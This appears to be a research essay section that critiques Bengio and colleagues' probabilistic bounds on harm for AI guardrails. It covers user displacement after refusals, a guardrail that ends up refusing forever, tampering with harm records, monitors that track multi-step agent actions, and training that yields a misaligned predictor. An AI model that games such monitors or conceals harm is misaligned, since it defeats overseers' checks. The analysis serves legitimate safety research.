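Researchers can also ask people to play the part of a refused user. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants rated refusals from an assigned benign or malicious point of view, but the researchers could not confirm that participants kept to it. A participant's guess at how a malicious user would feel is also weak evidence of what that user would do. Language models could play the same part far more cheaply. Researchers can use them to test whether a reworded request gets past the guardrail, because the guardrail's response is real. But the share of simulated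 users who go elsewhere after a refusal depends on how the developers build the simulation.

Experts can help estimate how much a refusal withholds by judging whether the answer contains a step that is hard to find in public sources. They have much less basis for estimating how many refused people would carry on, because few experts have seen how such a case ended.

Experiments on milder harms measure real outcomes, but the people who cause those harms may differ from those who would cause a catastrophe. Suppose refusals cut petty break-ins from 10% to 2%, mostly because casual offenders give up. If the same fivefold reduction applied to a catastrophe with h_A of one in a million, h_R would be 0.2 in a million. But if only well-funded groups could cause the catastrophe, and 90% of them found equally good help elsewhere, h_R would be 0.9 in a million.

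This uncertainty matters most for a guardrail that compares h_A with h_R. The log-odds rule with α = 0.5 would approve at an estimate of 0.9, which makes refusing look almost pointless, but would refuse at 0.2. No acceptable experiment can show which estimate is right, so for catastrophic misuse it seems safer to refuse based on h_A alone, unless refusing could itself lead to a catastrophe.

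## Does a probabilistic bound on harm survive its own effects?

When developers can't run an acceptable experiment on a catastrophic harm, they may look for a proof instead. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the probability of harm. Both formalise the committee described earlier, in which the guardrail relies on the most cautious theory that is still plausible. But users react to the guardrail's verdicts, and a bound is useful only if it still holds after they react.

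### What the bounds state

The bounds use these symbols:

- τ is a theory, meaning a full probability model of the observations that also gives a probability of harm. The true theory is τ*.
- P(τ) is the theory's prior probability, before any data.
- Z is the sequence of observations so far, and P(τ | Z) is the theory's posterior probability.
- x is the context, which for a guardrail includes the request and the action under review.
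- P(H | x, τ, Z) is the probability of harm according to τ.

The set of theories can be infinite but must be countable, and it must include τ* with a prior above zero.

The simpler bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two theories predict the same distribution. As data accumulate, the posterior of the true theory then approaches 1. The guardrail uses the theory τ̃ that maximises

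P(τ | Z) × P(H | x, τ, Z)

After some number of observations, N, the true theory is more probable than any other, and from then on

P(H | x, τ*, Z) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, Z)

The product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as large for τ̃ as for τ*. The posterior of τ̃ is no higher than that of τ*, so τ̃ must have at least as high a probability of harm. The theorem doesn't give a value for N, so developers can't tell whether the bound holds yet.

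The other bound lets each observation depend on all earlier ones. The true theory's posterior may then never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ × P(τ*). Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that the price ever rises by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, because otherwise people could expect to profit by buying the stock and waiting for that rise.

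The guardrail can therefore ignore very improbable theories. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a share κ (α in the paper) of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. With posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and κ = 0.05, it drops only the last theory. If κ < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those it keeps, so

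P(H | x, τ*, Z) ≤ the highest P(H | x, τ, Z) among the plausible theories

This holds at every step and in every context at once. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the data will ever cause the guardrail to drop the true theory. But if that happens, it may affect many requests. Developers also have to guess the true theory's prior to choose κ. If the prior is 1%, κ must be below 0.0005.

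### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random selection of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns about the true one from its rewards. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Seeking high rewards therefore risks an explosion, much as a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety.

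An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, the guardrail rules out every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds C, and the episode ends if no arm is left. The table summarises the results over 10,000 episodes.

| Estimate the guardrail uses | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory, unknown in practice | Near zero at low C, high at C = 0.10 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
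| Average over all theories, weighted by posterior | Zero at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Dependent-data bound, κ near 0 | Few, even at higher C | Low |
| Dependent-data bound, κ near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths reduce it at C = 0.10 |
| Independent-data bound | Few | Low |

At intermediate values of κ, the dependent-data bound performed about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The independent-data bound was very conservative here, even though its assumptions were false.

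With the experiment's 1,024 equally likely theories, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if κ is below about 0.00005, and a guardrail with κ near zero rejects almost every action. With larger values, the estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of those cases were less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, guardrails with a large κ usually underestimated the risk.

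The experiment includes one effect of verdicts, because ruling out an arm changes what the agent learns. It doesn't include displacement, because a rejected arm can't explode.

### What users' reactions do to the proofs

Verdicts break the independence assumption because users reword requests or leave after a refusal, so earlier verdicts affect later observations. The guardrail also determines which theories can be distinguished from the data. While it refuses every request of some kind, theories that disagree only about h_A for those requests predict the same records.

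Suppose h_A is 0.20 under the true theory, which has a prior of 1%, and 0.05 under a rival theory, which has a prior of 99%. An old guardrail refused all such requests, so no outcomes have changed these priors. A new guardrail that uses the independent-data bound picks the rival, because its prior times its h_A is 0.0495, compared with 0.002 for the true theory. The guardrail then approves the requests, since 0.05 is below the threshold C = 0.10. On average, it would take about 23 approvals, about five of them ending in harm, before the guardrail switched to the true theory. That many harms might be tolerable if they were stolen passwords, but not if they were catastrophes.

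The dependent-data bound avoids this mistake. With κ = 0.0004, the true theory stays plausible, the bound is 0.20, and the guardrail refuses. But refusals provide no evidence about h_A, so the bound stays valid without ever getting tighter, and the guardrail would refuse forever even if the rival were true.

This bound can also hold when users change their behaviour, because a theory can predict each observation from the whole history, including past verdicts. One theory might predict that users take more risks after a hundred approvals, and another that half of refused users switch to a different model. The proof requires that one theory on the list describe these reactions correctly.

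Suppose instead that the list contains only two theories, equally plausible at first, with constant risks of 2% and 12% per approval. The true risk is 2% for the first thousand approvals. Then criminals discover that the guardrail approves this kind of request, and the risk rises to 12%. The first thousand approvals led to 20 cases of harm, which makes the 12% theory look about 10³⁰ times less likely than the 2% theory. With κ = 0.02, the guardrail treats the 12% theory as plausible again only after about 550 more approvals, about 65 of which end in harm.

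A theory that predicted the change would have fitted the first thousand approvals just as well as the 2% theory, so it would still have been plausible when the risk rose.

### Is the true theory on the list?

The safety guarantee in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note that LessWrong's filter for AI-assisted writing rejected, argues that this requirement makes the guarantee circular. To know that the true theory has such a prior, developers would have to verify that the system models the world well enough to predict harm, which is the safety problem they started with.

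The objection is largely right, but the note overstates it by saying that nothing remains of the result if the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. But this offers little protection, because the theory that best predicts the data overall may still underestimate harm.

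In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues defend a similar assumption by making the list of theories enormous. Theories can be written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so the list should include every known scientific model. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its description. A correct theory of how users react to verdicts would then have a prior above zero, but that prior might be extremely small.

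If describing those reactions takes 100 extra bits, the theory's prior might be about 10⁻³⁰. For 95% confidence, κ would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², and any theory above that level could block an action. Data can still rule out many of these theories. If harm follows 2% of approvals, about 470 approvals are enough to rule out an initially plausible theory that predicts 20%. But no number of past approvals can rule out a theory that predicts 2% until today and 20% from tomorrow. Keeping the bound low enough to be useful is therefore much harder than getting the true theory onto the list, which is fairly easy.

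*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related objection, that a system can't identify the correct causal model without either acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that such assumptions are easy to find. Bengio had already acknowledged, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, that even unlimited observational data can fit several causal models. The dependent-data bound allows for this ambiguity because it uses the highest harm estimate among all the models that remain plausible. The objection is therefore more a reason to expect too many refusals than to doubt the proof.

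Verdicts can also affect which harms enter the records. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when someone records it. Both theories predict the same data until the recording fails. If κ is small enough, both stay plausible until then, so a guardrail that counts tampering with the records as harm could try to block the first attempt.

Even without tampering, a company's records can understate harm if it rarely learns what refused users do. If harm follows 5% of refusals and the company hears about a fifth of those cases, its records show harm after only 1% of refusals. The bound stays valid only if a theory on the list allows for the missing reports. But the same records also fit a theory in which harm follows 50% of refusals and the company hears about one case in fifty, so the bound may be far too high.

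The proofs also assume that the guardrail can calculate the posterior exactly. When a member of the team introduced Bengio and colleagues' paper online, they expected readers to object that obtaining an oracle that can do this is the hard part, and they agreed. They described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

### Bounding harm under both verdicts

An upper bound on h_A gives no information about h_R. Developers could limit both by applying the dependent-data bound to each verdict. This does not lower the confidence level, because the bound already holds for all contexts at once and the context can include the verdict.

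However, comparing the two upper bounds isn't enough, since they may come from different theories. Suppose four theories about the sedative question are plausible:

| Theory | h_A | h_R | h_A − h_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many refused users stop abruptly | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| Some users also misread the schedule | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Most users are already in poor health | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
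| Most refused users call a pharmacist | 0.05 | 0.01 | +0.04 |

Refusing is safer if the pharmacist theory is true, even though the upper bound is 0.15 for refusal and only 0.09 for approval.

The guardrail should instead calculate the difference within each theory and take the highest. As long as the true theory is in the plausible set, the true difference can't exceed that value. With only the first three theories, the highest difference is −0.06, so we can conclude with the stated confidence that approval is safer. Adding the pharmacist theory raises it to +0.04, so the bound no longer establishes that approval is safer.

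Developers then need a rule for undecided cases. They might choose the action whose worst mistake would add less harm. Approving could add up to 40 cases of harm per thousand requests and refusing could add up to 70, so under this rule they would approve. The rule is a choice about how to handle uncertainty and doesn't follow from the theorem.

The repair also needs more evidence and computation. Each theory has to predict what refused users do where the company can't observe them, so the pharmacist theory could stay plausible for years. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The guardrail would also need an estimate from each theory for every kind of refusal and warning.

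### Small approvals that add up

Many small risks can add up even if every estimate is correct. In the slot machine experiment, the guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many deaths at C = 0.10. If each of 25 pulls carries a 10% risk of explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore limit both how much each release adds to the log-odds of harm (α) and how much the whole deployment adds in total (A_safe).

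Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million if the system answers nothing, and each of 200 releases adds 0.05 to the log-odds. With α = 0.5, every release is far below the limit. If the increases add up, they total 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the risk to about 2%.

The guardrail misses this partly because its point of comparison moves. After 150 releases, the risk is about 0.18%, roughly 1,800 times its original level. The guardrail compares the next release with that 0.18%, so it measures only a small increase.

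The total increase may differ from the sum of the individual increases. Two answers with the same instructions add less than that sum, while two halves of a plan may add more. So even if a guardrail has the exact posterior, developers need to establish how the effects of individual releases combine before they can rely on the deployment staying within A_safe.

Dividing A_safe among a limited number of releases, as in the earlier example, can leave each with a tiny allowance. If A_safe is 1 and there are 200 releases, each could add 0.005. For a 1% risk, that is the difference between 1% and 1.005%, which is probably too small for any estimator to detect. The number of releases may also depend on the verdicts, because approvals can encourage people to ask for more. Bengio and colleagues leave running totals and limits that reset after each episode to future work. If the limit resets, a user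 could get a new allowance by opening a new conversation. A running total might eventually force the guardrail to refuse everyone, and some users would then go elsewhere.

Software can check how actions combine when they all belong to one recorded task. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this by tracking which earlier files each new file came from. When it blocked both forbidden and unclear actions, the rate of forbidden effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

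People found some of these combinations hard to spot even with help. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions when the violation depended on a link across several steps, whether they saw the monitor's summary or the full history. A guardrail for the public has a harder task because a criminal can spread requests over months, accounts and companies, and no single log contains them all.

### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

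The bounds describe an ideal calculation, but developers have to train a model to approximate it. The 2026 paper's main safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, according to the exact Bayesian posterior, the system that uses it would exceed A_safe with its guardrail in place.

They group predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from that posterior. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

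P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers initialise the model at random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor after training is at most one in a million.

The proof only averages over the bands, so the result depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no reward for causing harm. They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors.

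Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 initially healthy users to cause them all severe harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

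In practice, one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. For instance, a predictor might have learned that reassuring a user is always harmless. If one predictor in 10,000 in some band had learned this, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁴. The argument is therefore weakest for harms that can follow from a single mistake about how people react to approvals or refusals.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. They propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

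There is a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. This still assumes that a system using the exact posterior stays within A_safe. Bengio sees this as an advantage because more computing power could make the system safer, whereas in most accounts of catastrophic AI risk, more powerful systems are more dangerous.

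The theorem covers only misalignment that arises within the predictor. It excludes honest errors from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, and interactions between several predictors. Excluding honest errors matters a great deal for guardrails. If the training data contain nothing about refused users who switch to a more dangerous model, the exact posterior may underestimate h_R. The predictor could then count as safe under the theorem even though its refusals increase harm, and more computing power would only bring its estimate closer to the mistaken posterior.
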